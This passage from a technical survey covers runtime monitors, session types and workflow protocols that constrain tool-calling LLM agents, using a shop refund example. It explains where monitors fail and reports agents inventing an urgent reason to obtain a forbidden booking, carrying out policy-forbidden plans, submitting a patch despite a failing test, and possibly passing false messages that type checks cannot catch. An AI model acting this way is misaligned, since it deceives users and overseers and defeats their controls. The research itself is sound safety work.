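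Rule (e), that the agent closes every case before it stops, fails the second condition. A run that ended just after the agent opened a case would violate the rule, even though the agent could still have closed the case had the run continued. If the agent requests an unconfirmed refund while a case is open, a security automaton stops the run, which leaves the case open and so violates rule (e).

Edit automata are a more powerful model. They can suppress an action and let the run continue, and they can insert actions of their own. The two kinds of monitor treat the same four requests differently:

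| The model requests | Security automaton | Edit automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Open a case | Runs it | Runs it |
| Look up the customer | Runs it | Runs it |
| Refund without confirmation | Halts the run | Suppresses it |
| Stop | (the run is over) | Closes the case, then stops |

These powers let edit automata enforce some properties that are not safety properties. A harness that answers an illegal call with an error message is already suppressing it. Insertion is less common in agents, but it suits rule (e) because the harness has the case number of every open case. It would not suit a duty that requires judgement, such as writing the customer an explanation.

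An edit automaton can also hold back a series of actions until the whole series is known to be legal, then release them together. This rarely works for tool calls, because the model needs the result of one call to choose the next. Some events are beyond any monitor's control. If the shop promised a refund within an hour, the harness could check the time but could not keep the deadline from passing.

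### What a session monitor misses

A session type can also specify a monitor. *Monitoring Networks through Multiparty Session Types*, by Bocchi, Chen and colleagues, develops a theory of such monitors for distributed components that exchange messages. Frameworks of this kind guarantee correct communication in networks that mix statically checked components with monitored ones. *Monitoring Blackbox Implementations of Multiparty Session Protocols* (2023) extends monitoring to components whose structure is unknown and whose behaviour is observable only from outside, a description that also fits a language model.

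*On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice (Extended Version)* (Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas, 2021) examines how much a runtime monitor can detect in a conversation between two parties. Its tool, STMonitor, turns a session type into a Scala program that sits between the parties. The program forwards a message only if the session type allows the message's label and the message's value has the right type. An agent's harness sits in the same position, between the model and the tools.

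Bartolo Burlò and colleagues compared the monitor's verdicts with those of a type checker. A monitor is sound if it flags only programs that would fail the type check, and complete if it flags every such program in at least one run. They proved that their monitors are sound, and that no monitor that sees only the messages can be both sound and complete, except for the trivial type `end`.

The proof has two cases. In the first, the type requires the program to send a message, but the program never does. A complete monitor would have to flag it without having received a message, but then it would also flag a correct program that was about to send one. In the second case, the type requires the program to handle both `yes` and `no`, but the program has no code for `no`. As long as the customer says yes, the program sends the same messages as a correct program, so the monitor can't flag this program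 without also flagging the correct one. A type checker catches both mistakes by reading the code.

For the shop, this gives the following limits:

| Mistake | Does the monitor flag it? |
|---|---|
| The agent requests a refund in the state Known | Yes |
| The agent sends text where the type requires a number | Yes |
| The agent waits when it should send | No |
| The agent stops before the session has ended | Only if it receives a signal that the agent has stopped |
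| The agent has no code for an answer it may receive | No |

A timeout would not solve the third problem, because a slow program is not necessarily wrong. The fourth problem is easier in the case of agents, because the harness can detect that the model is stopping when it sends a message without a tool call.

A monitor can also check things the session type leaves out. STMonitor lets developers attach assertions about values to a type. Type checking ignores them, but the generated monitor tests them. The session type for refunds accepted a client that asked the customer about a refund of 60 and then paid 600. A monitor with the assertion `amount == approved` would stop the payment.

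### Does a legal continuation exist?

Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues, monitors rules that depend on both the order of calls and the data in them. Developers write these rules with five predicates:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂) | Every call to P that satisfies φ₁ comes after a call to Q that satisfies φ₂ |
| After(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂) | Every call to P that satisfies φ₁ comes before a call to Q that satisfies φ₂ |
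| Seq(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂) | The run contains a call to P and a later call to Q that satisfy the conditions |
| Forall(P, φ) | Every call to P satisfies φ |
| Exists(P, φ) | At least one call to P satisfies φ |

A condition can use `output(f)`, the result of an earlier call f. It can also use `state(...)`, which calls a read-only function that the tool's developer supplies to look something up in the current database. If `lookup` returns a customer number, rules (a) and (c) become:

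```
before(read_order(order_id=o), True,
       f:lookup(email=.*),
       output(f) != "not found" &&
       state(owner(o)) == output(f))

before(refund(order_id=o, amount=.*, payment_method=m), True,
       f:lookup(email=.*),
       output(f) != "not found" &&
       state(owner(o)) == output(f) &&
       state(payment_method_same(o, m)) == true)
```

The first specification is stricter than rule (a) because it also requires the customer who was looked up to own the order. The three-state machine records only that some lookup has happened. The difference mattered in one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, where a customer identified herself correctly and then asked to return somebody else's order. Under AgentSpec, a competing system, the agent tried to read the order, while Agent-C rejected the call.

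Agent-C translates each specification into first-order logic. If φ stands for the conditions on the lookup, the first specification becomes

∀t. tool(t) = read_order ⇒ ∃t′ < t. tool(t′) = lookup ∧ φ(t, t′)

where t and t′ are positions in the trace. Before running a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. It would be too strict to require that every possible continuation obeys the rules, since the agent could always break one later. Agent-C therefore asks whether at least one continuation obeys them, which means that this formula must be satisfiable:

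(trace so far, including the proposed call) ∧ (rules)

If the agent tries to read an order before doing a lookup, no later action can correct the sequence, so the formula is unsatisfiable and Agent-C rejects the call. Under rule (e), `After(open_case(id=k), True, close_case(id=j), j == k)`, the formula remains satisfiable while a case is open, because the agent may still close it. When the model tries to stop, Agent-C adds an end marker that allows no further calls, and the formula becomes unsatisfiable if any case is still open.

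Rule (b), which requires a refund to come immediately after the customer confirms, can't be expressed in this language because none of the predicates can refer to the next or previous step. In the experiments, a tool called `action_confirmed` records the customer's approval of a named action on a given order, and the specification requires this record before the action. Under this specification, one approval would cover two refunds on the same order. Because the model itself calls `action_confirmed`, the check shows only that the model recorded an approval, which the customer may not have given.

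### Agent-C's results and its theorem

When Agent-C rejects a call, it has the model generate another. With an open model, it can discard just the faulty part of the output and sample again from there. With a commercial model, whose probabilities it can't access, it has to prompt again from the beginning. If several attempts fail, it records an error message for the model's next turn.

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with two other guards, AgentSpec and DynaGuard, on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In AgentSpec, developers write rules, each with a trigger, conditions and a response. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call against a policy in ordinary English. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-32B, an open model. "Completed" counts only tasks that the agent finished without breaking the policy.

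| Guard | Retail: followed policy | Retail: completed | Airline: followed policy | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |
| AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| None | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |

Agent-C rejects every call that would break its specification, so its scores of 100% are expected and the completion rates are more informative. Its completion rate was much higher than AgentSpec's on the retail tasks and slightly lower on the airline tasks. The comparison with the unguarded agent partly reflects how completion is defined, since an unguarded agent that finishes a task but breaks a rule gets no credit. Agent-C also took longer, averaging 480 seconds per task compared with 333 for the unguarded agent.

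Stronger models had less to gain on ordinary tasks. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the retail policy in 93% of them, and Agent-C raised its completion rate from 76.5% to 80.5%. But Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without a guard, Sonnet followed the policy in only four of these and carried out the forbidden plan in five. With Agent-C, it followed the policy in all 17.

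Kamath and colleagues proved that if a trace has a legal continuation under the specification, it still has one after Agent-C accepts another call. They also proved that every run that ends without an error obeys the whole specification. This guarantee doesn't cover runs that end in error, so it doesn't ensure that every case gets closed.

The proof assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data. In a shop, a colleague or a second agent could change an order's payment method after Agent-C checks it but before the refund goes through. To prevent this, the payment service would have to check the method and issue the refund in a single transaction. The guarantee also depends on the solver's answers and the functions that read the database being correct. If the solver runs out of time, Agent-C rejects the call, so a slow solver makes the agent less useful but not less safe.

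### What the agent does after a refusal

Blocking a call doesn't tell the model what to do instead. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a user asks for business class on a short flight. The company's manual allows this only for an urgent reason, so the agent should book economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but suggested no alternative, and five runs ended without a flight booked.

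DynaGuard gives reasons for its refusals, but the reasons can be wrong. On another task, it blocked 50 calls in a row because the agent had not asked the user for confirmation, though the manual didn't require confirmation for those calls. DynaGuard's judge has no record of which calls it has already blocked, so it can repeat the same objection indefinitely.

A third guard, Progent, checks each call's arguments against rules that a language model can rewrite during the run. In one domain, the agent could install software only after certain checks. The model should have rewritten the rules to allow the installation once those checks had passed, but it did so only once in all the runs. In the flight task, Progent's rule accepted any valid travel class, so it didn't stop the business-class booking. Some agents invented an urgent reason to get that booking.

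### MENTOR's game

MENTOR blocks illegal calls and also suggests legal ones that bring the task closer to completion. It states rules about order in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Rule (e) can be written as

G(opened(k) → F closed_ok(k))

G means "at every step", and F means "now or at some later step before the run ends". The formula applies to each case k separately, so closing one case doesn't count for another. The proposition `closed_ok` is true only if the tool reports success. A failed attempt to close the case therefore leaves the duty open.

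MENTOR compiles such formulas into a game on a finite graph. The agent chooses a call, and then the environment (everything outside the agent) chooses the result. Each position in the game records what the rules still require. From the graph, MENTOR computes which calls are unsafe and which make progress. An unsafe call breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. For rule (e), the game has two positions for the agent:

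| Position | Call | Verdict | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No case open | Open a case | Safe | Case open, if the tool succeeds |
| No case open | Stop | Safe | End |
| Case open | Read an order | Safe, no progress | Case open |
| Case open | Close the case | Progress | No case open if the tool succeeds, otherwise Case open |
| Case open | Stop | Unsafe | (blocked) |

The agent can still read orders while a case is open, but MENTOR extends the result with a reminder of the open duty and a suggested call. If the model tries to stop, MENTOR blocks the attempt and suggests closing the case. Agent-C would end the run with an error here.

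Even so, MENTOR doesn't guarantee rule (e). The tool that closes cases may keep failing, or the model may not follow the suggestion. To prevent endless runs, MENTOR lets the agent stop after a set number of calls (25 in the main experiments), even if a duty is still open. The shop could get a stronger guarantee by having the harness close the case itself, as an edit automaton would.

Temporal logic can also express the word "immediately" in rule (b). If X means "at the next step" and `confirmed` is true at a step where the customer says yes, the rule is

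¬refund ∧ G(X refund → confirmed)

The first part rules out a refund as the first action. However, Anand and colleagues explain that MENTOR isn't suitable for tasks that require conversation with people, because it checks only tool calls, not what the agent writes. In their tests, the agent received the whole request at the start.

A separate set of constraints covers the arguments. If the model tries to send a refund to the wrong card, a solver can find the permitted value, and MENTOR can suggest the same call with the original card. Such constraints can also require an argument to match an earlier result. In a test of patient registration, an unguarded Qwen3 agent often looked up a patient's insurance status and other details and then submitted different ones. The benchmark, SOP-Bench, didn't check the arguments, and 68% of the unguarded runs it scored as successful contained this mistake,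 compared with none of the successful runs with MENTOR.

### Advice or altered probabilities

MENTOR can deliver its verdicts in two ways. The prompt shield adds text to the tool result stating which rule the model broke and which call to make instead. The token shield changes the token probabilities as the model writes a call. It gives tokens that lead only to unsafe calls a probability of zero, as in ordinary constrained decoding, and adds ηb to the probability of tokens that lead to progress. Anand and colleagues set η to 0.5, and b is a counter that starts at 1 and grows with every step at which the model doesn't make the suggested call.

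Suppose a case is open, each tool name is one token, and the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to stopping. The last column assumes that the model first reads an order and then assigns the same probabilities again.

| Call | Model alone | Mask only | Mask and boost, b = 1 | Mask and boost, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read an order | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Close the case | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

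With the mask alone, the model would most likely read another order. The boost makes closing the case the most likely call, and that call becomes more likely the longer the model delays.

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and reported Pass^5, the share of tasks in which all five runs succeeded. The next table shows the percentages for two small open models (about eight billion parameters each) in the four domains of the MANTRA benchmark. The paper contains two sets of results without a shield, so the table gives a range where they differ.

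| Domain (tasks) | Llama 3.1: none | Llama 3.1: prompt | Llama 3.1: token | Qwen3: none | Qwen3: prompt | Qwen3: token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (47) | 0–6 | 21 | 38 | 28–45 | 64 | 55 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (43) | 7–21 | 9 | 42 | 33–44 | 77 | 37 |
| τ²-retail (57) | 5 | 18 | 30 | 11–16 | 26–28 | 40 |
| τ²-airline (44) | 20–34 | 36 | 57 | 32–36 | 57 | 61 |

The prompt shield works only if the model follows its advice, and Llama often didn't. In one Sneaky Sasquatch task, the agent had to check the inventory before giving a patient food. The prompt shield blocked Llama's attempt to give food and named the inventory check as the next call. Llama made other calls instead, tried again to give the food and never treated the patient. With the token shield, Llama checked the inventory, found cheese and completed the task.

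The prompt shield does sometimes work with weak models, however. On the AgentOrca benchmark, it raised Llama's Pass^5 from 0% to 76% on 51 banking tasks and from 0% to 85% on 39 healthcare tasks. The token shield reached only 43% and 59%. Two commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also did better with the prompt shield in all four MANTRA domains, by 3 to 27 percentage points. The standard errors were around seven points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

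MENTOR usually outperformed the other guards. In the Operations domain, Qwen3 succeeded in 62% of single runs without a guard, 34% with DynaGuard, 66% with Progent, 71% with AgentSpec and 80% with MENTOR's prompt shield. With the larger Qwen3.6, however, AgentSpec reached 84% and the prompt shield 79%. For this comparison, Anand and colleagues generated AgentSpec's rules with their own method.

MENTOR's verdicts also depend on a language model, the labeler, which turns the user's request and any free-text tool results into facts that the monitor can use. If those facts are wrong, the monitor can block the right call even when it applies its rules perfectly. In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, with Qwen3 as the agent and GPT-4.1 as the labeler, the agent succeeded in all three runs on 80% of tasks. With any of five open models as the labeler, the figure was between 2% and 7%, far worse than with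 no shield. A small open model trained for the job reached 68%. In τ²-retail, the choice of labeler made little difference.

### Dividing the rules between a checker and a monitor

A static check can settle whatever depends only on the text of a program or protocol. A monitor is necessary for facts that appear during the run. Most of the shop's rules contain some of each:

| Rule | Before the run | During the run |
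|---|---|---|
| (a) Look up the customer first | The program or protocol puts the lookup first | Whether the lookup succeeded and the customer owns the order |
| (b) Refund only right after a yes | A refund is possible only directly after a yes | What the customer answered, and whether the amounts match |
| (c) Refund to the original method | The model's code can't choose the method | Which method paid for this order |
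| (d) Keep order data inside | The code has no path from order data to outside recipients | Whether a particular recipient works for the company |
| (e) Close every case | No path through the program ends with a case open | Whether the tool really closed the case |

The middle column applies in full only to agents that write programs. For these agents, a monitor has to cover only what the compiler can't prove, as in ETAS.

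When the model makes calls one at a time, the monitor must also enforce their order. A static check can then examine only the protocol that the monitor follows, as Concordat's static check does.

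## How can several agents and people follow one typed protocol?

Suppose the shop requires a supervisor to approve every refund. The agent now talks to two people, and two separate session types can't relate one person's answer to the other's. The cash machine that served a customer and a bank had the same problem.

With two parties, one type describes the whole conversation, because the other party's type is its dual. This fails with three parties, as Honda, Yoshida and Carbone (2008) explain in *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types*. In their example, two buyers pool their money for a book. The seller quotes a price to both, the first buyer tells the second how much she can pay, and the second accepts or quits. Splitting this exchange into three two-party sessions would lose the order of messages between sessions. Their theory therefore starts from a global type, which describes every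 message among all the participants.

In the notation of later work, a global type has the form

p → q : {l₁(T₁).G₁, …, lₙ(Tₙ).Gₙ}

Participant p picks a label lᵢ and sends it to q with a value of type Tᵢ, and the conversation continues as Gᵢ. The shop's refund could have this global type, which treats the payment as a message to the customer:

```
G = Agent → Supervisor : propose(Amount).
    Supervisor → Agent :
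      { approve: Agent → Customer : offer(Amount).
                 Customer → Agent :
                   { yes: Agent → Customer : refund(Amount). end,
                     no:  end },
        reject:  Agent → Customer : decline(Text). end }
```

The supervisor decides before the customer does because rule (b) requires the payment to come immediately after the customer's yes.

### Projecting the refund protocol

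Projection derives a local type for each participant from G. A message from p to q becomes a choice (⊕) in p's type and a branch (&) in q's type. It disappears from everyone else's type, and projection then has to merge whatever those participants do in the different branches. For G, the results are:

```
Agent      = Supervisor ⊕ propose(Amount).
             Supervisor & { approve: Customer ⊕ offer(Amount).
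                                     Customer & { yes: Customer ⊕ refund(Amount). end,

no:  end },
                            reject:  Customer ⊕ decline(Text). end }

Supervisor = Agent & propose(Amount).
             Agent ⊕ { approve: end, reject: end }

Customer   = Agent & { offer(Amount): Agent ⊕ { yes: Agent & refund(Amount). end,

no:  end },
                       decline(Text): end }
```

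A type checker can now check each program against its own local type without seeing the other programs. If every program passes, the messages follow G and the session doesn't get stuck. For a model that makes single calls, the harness can use the type Agent as the specification for a monitor.

The customer has no part in the supervisor's decision but acts differently depending on it. The 2008 rule required an uninvolved participant to behave identically in every branch, so it would have rejected G. Later systems relaxed the rule. Hou, Yoshida and Kuhn (2024), in *Less is More Revisited*, define when two branches are mergeable:

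| What the participant does in the two branches | Merged type |
|---|---|
| Receives different labels from the same sender | Receives either label |
| Receives from different senders | undefined |
| Sends different labels | undefined |
| Receives the same label with different types of value | undefined |
| Receives a message in one branch and stops in the other | undefined |

The first row applies to the customer, who learns which branch the supervisor chose by receiving `offer` or `decline`. Without `decline`, the last row would apply, and the customer couldn't tell whether to keep waiting.

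### A choice with no projection

Suppose the supervisor also has to finish the paperwork, which depends on the customer's answer:

```
Customer → Agent :
  { yes: Agent → Customer : refund(Amount). Supervisor → Agent : sign_off. end,
    no:  Supervisor → Agent : cancel. end }
```

Projection onto the supervisor has to merge sending `sign_off` with sending `cancel`, and that merge is undefined. The protocol requires the supervisor to act on an answer that only the agent has received. The agent can fix this by sending the supervisor `paid` in one branch and `dropped` in the other. The merge then succeeds because the supervisor receives a different label in each branch.

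*agentsparty*, an experimental Python library, applies this check to language-model agents. In its main example, a writer revises a draft until a reviewer approves it and then sends the article to whoever requested it. If the protocol sends the requester no message after a rejection, the library refuses to start the session, before it calls any model. The error message names the requester and the two branches, and recommends adding a message to each branch. The library does not guarantee deadlock freedom.

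Merging also rejects some protocols that would work. *On Global Types and Multi-Party Session* (2012) gives an example in which a participant receives its first message from one sender in one branch and from another sender in the other. The participant could wait to see which sender's message arrives first, but the merge rule compares only the two local types and treats them as incompatible.

The theory has also needed repairs. Older proofs for the relaxed rule assumed that any two participants' local types would be dual if messages to everyone else were ignored. This can fail when one participant's messages to another depend on a third's messages. Hou and colleagues kept the projection rules and replaced the faulty assumption with a relation between the global type and all the local types together. In a thesis that formalized the 2008 theory for machine checking, Tirore found a counterexample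 to that theory's subject reduction theorem, the claim that a well-typed system stays well typed as it runs.

### Generating everyone's program

With multiparty session types, programmers write each participant's program and check it against a local type. In choreographic programming, the global description is itself a program, and a compiler generates the participants' programs from it. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bookseller example. The buyer sends a title, the seller computes a price and sends it back, and the buyer announces whether the price is within budget. If it is, they exchange the book for the money. Each `send` in the choreography becomes a send in one program and a receive in the other, so a programmer can't forget to write either one.

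*Mech* (2026) proves that this rules out deadlocks by showing that an unfinished projectable choreography can always take another step, and that the generated programs behave as the choreography does. *A Principled Approach to Concurrency, Nondeterminism, and Asynchrony in Choreographies* (2026) proves a similar result, also for projectable choreographies, when senders don't wait for their messages to arrive.

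### ZipperGen adds the missing messages

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, designed a language for which projection is always defined. Their Python implementation is called ZipperGen. A message sequence chart, a standard diagram from telecommunications, has one vertical line per participant and an arrow for each message. Each chart shows one run, and a ZipperGen workflow describes a set of charts. In slightly simplified notation, the refund might look like this:

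```
act Agent : amount = work_out_refund(order)
msg Agent(amount) -> Supervisor(amount)
act Supervisor : ok = review(amount)
if ok@Supervisor then {
    msg Agent(amount) -> Customer(amount)
    act Customer : yes = answer(amount)
    if yes@Customer then { act Agent : receipt = pay(amount) }
    else { ε }
} else { ε }
```

An `act` line can be a model call, a tool call or a person's decision. ZipperGen treats each as an opaque function with typed inputs and outputs. It relies on `review` returning true or false, but not on which value it returns. The symbol ε stands for doing nothing.

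The workflow also fixes which data each action uses. The agent pays the same `amount` that it sent to the supervisor and the customer, which a plain session type can't guarantee.

Every branch and loop has an owner, written after the @ sign, who alone decides which way it goes. During projection, ZipperGen makes the owner send this decision to every other participant who appears inside the branch or loop. These control messages carry a tag that ordinary messages can't have, so no program can confuse the two. The agent's generated program is, in outline:

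```
amount = work_out_refund(order)
send amount to Supervisor
receive decision from Supervisor
if true:
    send amount to Customer
    receive decision from Customer
    if true:
        receipt = pay(amount)
```

The customer also receives the supervisor's decision, so the author doesn't have to add a `decline` message. The paperwork example becomes projectable too. The supervisor appears in both branches of the customer's choice, so the customer's program sends the answer to both the supervisor and the agent.

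Bollig and colleagues use a small loop to show that some protocols can't work without control messages:

```
while heads@A do {
    act A : heads = toss()
    act B : b = step()
} exit { ε }
```

B has to take one step for each of A's coin tosses. But only A sees the coin, and the workflow contains no message to B, so B would have to guess when to stop. In the generated programs, A sends B "true" before each round and "false" at the end. If `heads` starts as true and the tosses come up heads, heads, tails, A sends "true" three times and then "false", and B takes three steps.

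Control messages also prevent confusion about order. In another example, a planner may send a plan to a human reviewer before sending it to an executor, and the reviewer and executor both report to an orchestrator. The workflow requires the orchestrator to take the reviewer's critique first, but the executor may finish before the reviewer. If the orchestrator processed messages as they arrived, it would then take the executor's result too early, and the run could no longer finish correctly. The planner therefore sends the orchestrator a control message that a review is under way, so the orchestrator waits for the critique.

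### What the Lean proofs establish

Bollig and colleagues proved two main results about the generated programs and checked all their proofs in Lean 4, a proof assistant. First, with control messages removed, the programs' complete runs are exactly those the workflow describes. Second, the programs are deadlock-free, meaning that every partial run can continue to a complete one.

The hard part of the proof is handling participants that move at different speeds. One may have started the second half of a workflow while another is still in the first. The central lemma shows that the slower participants can always finish the first half in a way that fits what the faster ones have already done.

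Given Tirore's counterexample, machine checking is an advantage. But the proofs cover the formal language, not the Python code, which must implement it correctly. They also don't show that a workflow is sensible. In the planner example, the executor carries out the plan without waiting for the human reviewer, whose critique affects only the final report. That is harmless for a draft, but with the same pattern, the shop would pay the customer while the supervisor was still reading. To prevent this, whoever writes the workflow must make the payment depend on the approval, as the refund workflow does.

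### Workflows that a model plans

With ZipperGen, a planning model can also write the global workflow during a run. The system parses the workflow, checks its types and data flow, and projects it into a program for each participant. Having the model write these programs separately would be error-prone, because it would have to match every send with a receive in every branch. If the workflow fails the checks, the model gets the error message and tries again. An accepted workflow has the same deadlock guarantee as one written by hand, since the proof covers every well-typed workflow.

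Bollig and colleagues tested this on a calculation, (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − x), which the planner had to divide among three calculators. If x was 3, the last term divided by zero, and the instructions defined the whole answer to be 0. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts per run:

| Model | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted within eight | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
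| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their acceptance rates are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4.1's row is more useful. All ten of its workflows passed the checks and ran to the end, but four returned −10 instead of 0 because they applied the zero rule only to the division.

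The same could happen with refunds. If the list of actions includes `pay`, the planner can write a deadlock-free workflow that pays without asking anyone. By default, a planned workflow can use only the actions the developer supplies, and it can't read the outer workflow's variables. So the shop could leave `pay` off the list and keep the payment in the outer, handwritten workflow.

### XFlow gates shared state

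ZipperGen controls who communicates when. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *XFlow*, focus on when a participant's output may influence the others. An XFlow protocol is a readable document with executable blocks. It declares the shared values, called symbols, and specifies which participants may read and write each one. For example:

```
symbols:
  refund_amount:
    type: number
    source_policy: agent_only
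    commit_policy: requires_human
```

An amount supplied by the agent starts as "proposed". It becomes "validated" once it passes the type and source checks, and "committed" once a person approves it. Later stages can require a committed value before they run, and the runtime can block a tool until a required event, such as a customer's confirmation, has occurred. If a value changes, XFlow marks the values derived from it as stale, so a total calculated from an old price isn't treated as current.

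XFlow's compiler checks before the run that every symbol, stage and participant exists and that no participant writes a symbol without permission. During the run, a central runtime holds the state and selects who acts next, so the protocol isn't projected into separate programs. Li and colleagues don't prove deadlock freedom.

They tested XFlow on τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench, by wrapping its constraints around an ordinary tool-calling agent. The cells show percentages without and with XFlow:

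| Model | Domain | Task solved | Policy followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Retail | 65.5 → 63.2 | 96.5 → 100 | 63.2 → 63.2 |
| | Airline | 61.2 → 62.0 | 91.8 → 100 | 56.2 → 62.0 |
| | Telecom | 56.1 → 56.1 | 77.2 → 82.5 | 43.3 → 46.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Retail | 87.6 → 85.8 | 95.6 → 99.1 | 83.7 → 85.0 |
| | Airline | 81.6 → 85.7 | 87.8 → 93.9 | 71.6 → 80.4 |
| | Telecom | 99.1 → 100 | 63.7 → 100 | 63.1 → 100 |

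The telecom result for DeepSeek stands out because the unguarded agent solved nearly every task while breaking the policy in more than a third of them. Most of the other gains are modest. Compliance stayed below 100% in three rows, so XFlow evidently didn't enforce every constraint by blocking tools. Li and colleagues write that XFlow can either block a tool or only nudge the agent.

Li and colleagues measure compliance strictly. In one airline task, the agent asked whether a passenger's date of birth was still correct. The customer said yes and added, "Just update the name." The agent updated the name, and they counted a violation because the customer had confirmed the date but not the change, though many people would have taken that reply as consent.

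XFlow also raised the success rate of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified from 77.4% to 79.8%. In one task, the agent without XFlow submitted a patch that turned a number into text, even though the agent's own test had failed. With XFlow, the agent couldn't submit until a test passed, and its second patch was correct. On CorpusQA, which asks questions about very long collections of documents, accuracy rose by 2.4 points with Qwen and 0.9 with DeepSeek. XFlow wrapped a single agent in both the customer-service and coding tests, so these tests are evidence for gating tools and state, but not for coordinating several agents.

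### Why would an agent follow the protocol?

A customer might send an agent that works for them rather than for the shop. The shop can't generate or inspect that agent's program, but it can check the messages it receives. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes software that tests each message between negotiating agents against specific rules at run time. However, an agent can still exploit the protocol while obeying every rule about messages.

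Gopinathan and colleagues designed Pact to analyse such incentives. It adds three constructs to a choreography:

| Construct | In the bookseller protocol |
|---|---|
| A choice by a participant | The seller picks any price, and the buyer accepts or refuses |
| What a participant values | The buyer cares about the book's quality |
| A fact that no participant controls | The quality of the book |

With these additions, each protocol corresponds to a game in the mathematical sense, with players, moves, information and payoffs. The protocol lists what each participant values but not how much, because a sensible negotiator would not reveal the amounts honestly. Each participant fills in its own estimates before deciding whether to take part.

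Gopinathan and colleagues also built a solver in which each player simulates the other's reasoning to a limited depth. At the shallowest level, the buyer treats a high price as a sign of a good book, so it becomes more willing to buy as the price rises. The seller anticipates this and charges high prices for bad books too. As the reasoning gets deeper, the price affects the buyer's decision less. This partly reproduces the "market for lemons", a classic economics result about buyers who can't judge quality.

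The same analysis would suit the shop. The refund protocol accepts true and false claims alike, so a customer can get a refund by saying that a camera arrived broken even if it didn't. A designer who saw this in the game could require the customer to return the camera before the shop pays. Pact is still preliminary. Its developers have not yet formally defined its semantics or proved that the translation into games is correct, and a language model may not play as the solver predicts.

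### Silence and false messages

Deadlock freedom requires only that a run can continue to a proper end. If the supervisor is on holiday and `review` never returns, the agent and the customer wait indefinitely, but this isn't formally a deadlock because the supervisor could still answer. A model call that hangs has the same effect. ZipperGen stores pending human decisions in a database, so they survive a restart and the person isn't asked twice, but Bollig and colleagues leave for future work how to handle calls that never return.

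A timeout would need its own rules. If the shop treated a day's silence as a rejection, the supervisor's approval might arrive after the agent had turned the customer away. The protocol would have to specify whether to ignore the late approval or reopen the case.

The proofs also assume that every loop ends. In Bollig and colleagues' medical example, two models exchange verdicts on a diagnosis until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. The limit works only because an ordinary function counts the rounds correctly. The two models may also agree on the wrong diagnosis, in which case the workflow still finishes without an error.

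Types don't catch false messages either. The agent could tell the supervisor that a camera arrived broken when the customer never said so, and the message would still have the right label and type. Li and colleagues acknowledge that XFlow's checks also verify only the shape of a value, not whether it is true.

The global type can help a designer find where such a message would do damage. In G, everything the supervisor learns comes from the agent. The shop could add its order database as a fourth participant that sends the order directly to the supervisor. The supervisor could then compare the agent's proposal with a record the model didn't write.

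## What do workflow languages and current tool interfaces already type?

Developers faced the shop's problem long before language models. In the early 2000s, companies began connecting their web services, so one order might involve a shop, a bank and a courier, each with its own software. BPEL is an XML language for such processes, and the standards body OASIS published version 2.0 in 2007. A BPEL program describes the process from one company's side. It specifies which services to call, which messages to wait for, and which steps to run in sequence or in parallel.

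Before a process starts, a BPEL engine checks many message types and some facts about the process's structure, such as whether steps wait for each other in a circle. It doesn't check that the process answers every request it accepts, so if a process ends with a request unanswered, the engine raises a `missingReply` fault at run time. This resembles a breach of rule (e), that the agent closes every case, and a session type would catch it in advance.

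A single WS-CDL description covered the messages among all the participating companies. The World Wide Web Consortium published WS-CDL as a candidate standard in 2005 but never completed it. Scribble, which Honda, Yoshida and others developed, is a practical notation for multiparty session types. Its tools check a global protocol and derive a state machine for each participant.

*Hybrid Session Verification through Endpoint API Generation* (Hu and Yoshida, 2016) turns these state machines into Java code with one class per state. In the shop example, the class for Known would have no `refund` method, so an ordinary Java compiler would reject a refund in that state. Java has no linear types, so the compiler would let a program call `refund` twice on the same Confirmed object, but the generated code would catch the second call at run time. The same approach would suit agents that write code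 in any common typed language.

In Jolie, a programming language for services, an interface lists each operation with the types of its request and response. The running service checks each message against these types. The order of operations is defined only in the service's program, so a client can't learn it from the interface. An agent's tool list also leaves out the order in which tools should be called.

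### Testing a refund workflow for soundness

Van der Aalst (1997), in *Verification of Workflow Nets*, defined what it means for a whole workflow to be well formed. A workflow net is a kind of Petri net, a diagram in which places hold tokens and each step takes tokens from some places and puts tokens in others. It has one start place and one end place, and everything else lies on a path between them. With one token in the start place, the net is sound if:

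- from every situation it can reach, it can still finish with a single token in the end place and none elsewhere;
- whenever a token reaches the end place, no other tokens remain;
- every step can happen in at least one run.

Suppose the shop saves time by reading the order's payment method while the customer decides:

| Step | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| Look up customer | start | question, card |
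| Customer says yes | question | agreed |
| Customer says no | question | end |
| Read payment method | card | method |
| Refund | agreed, method | end |

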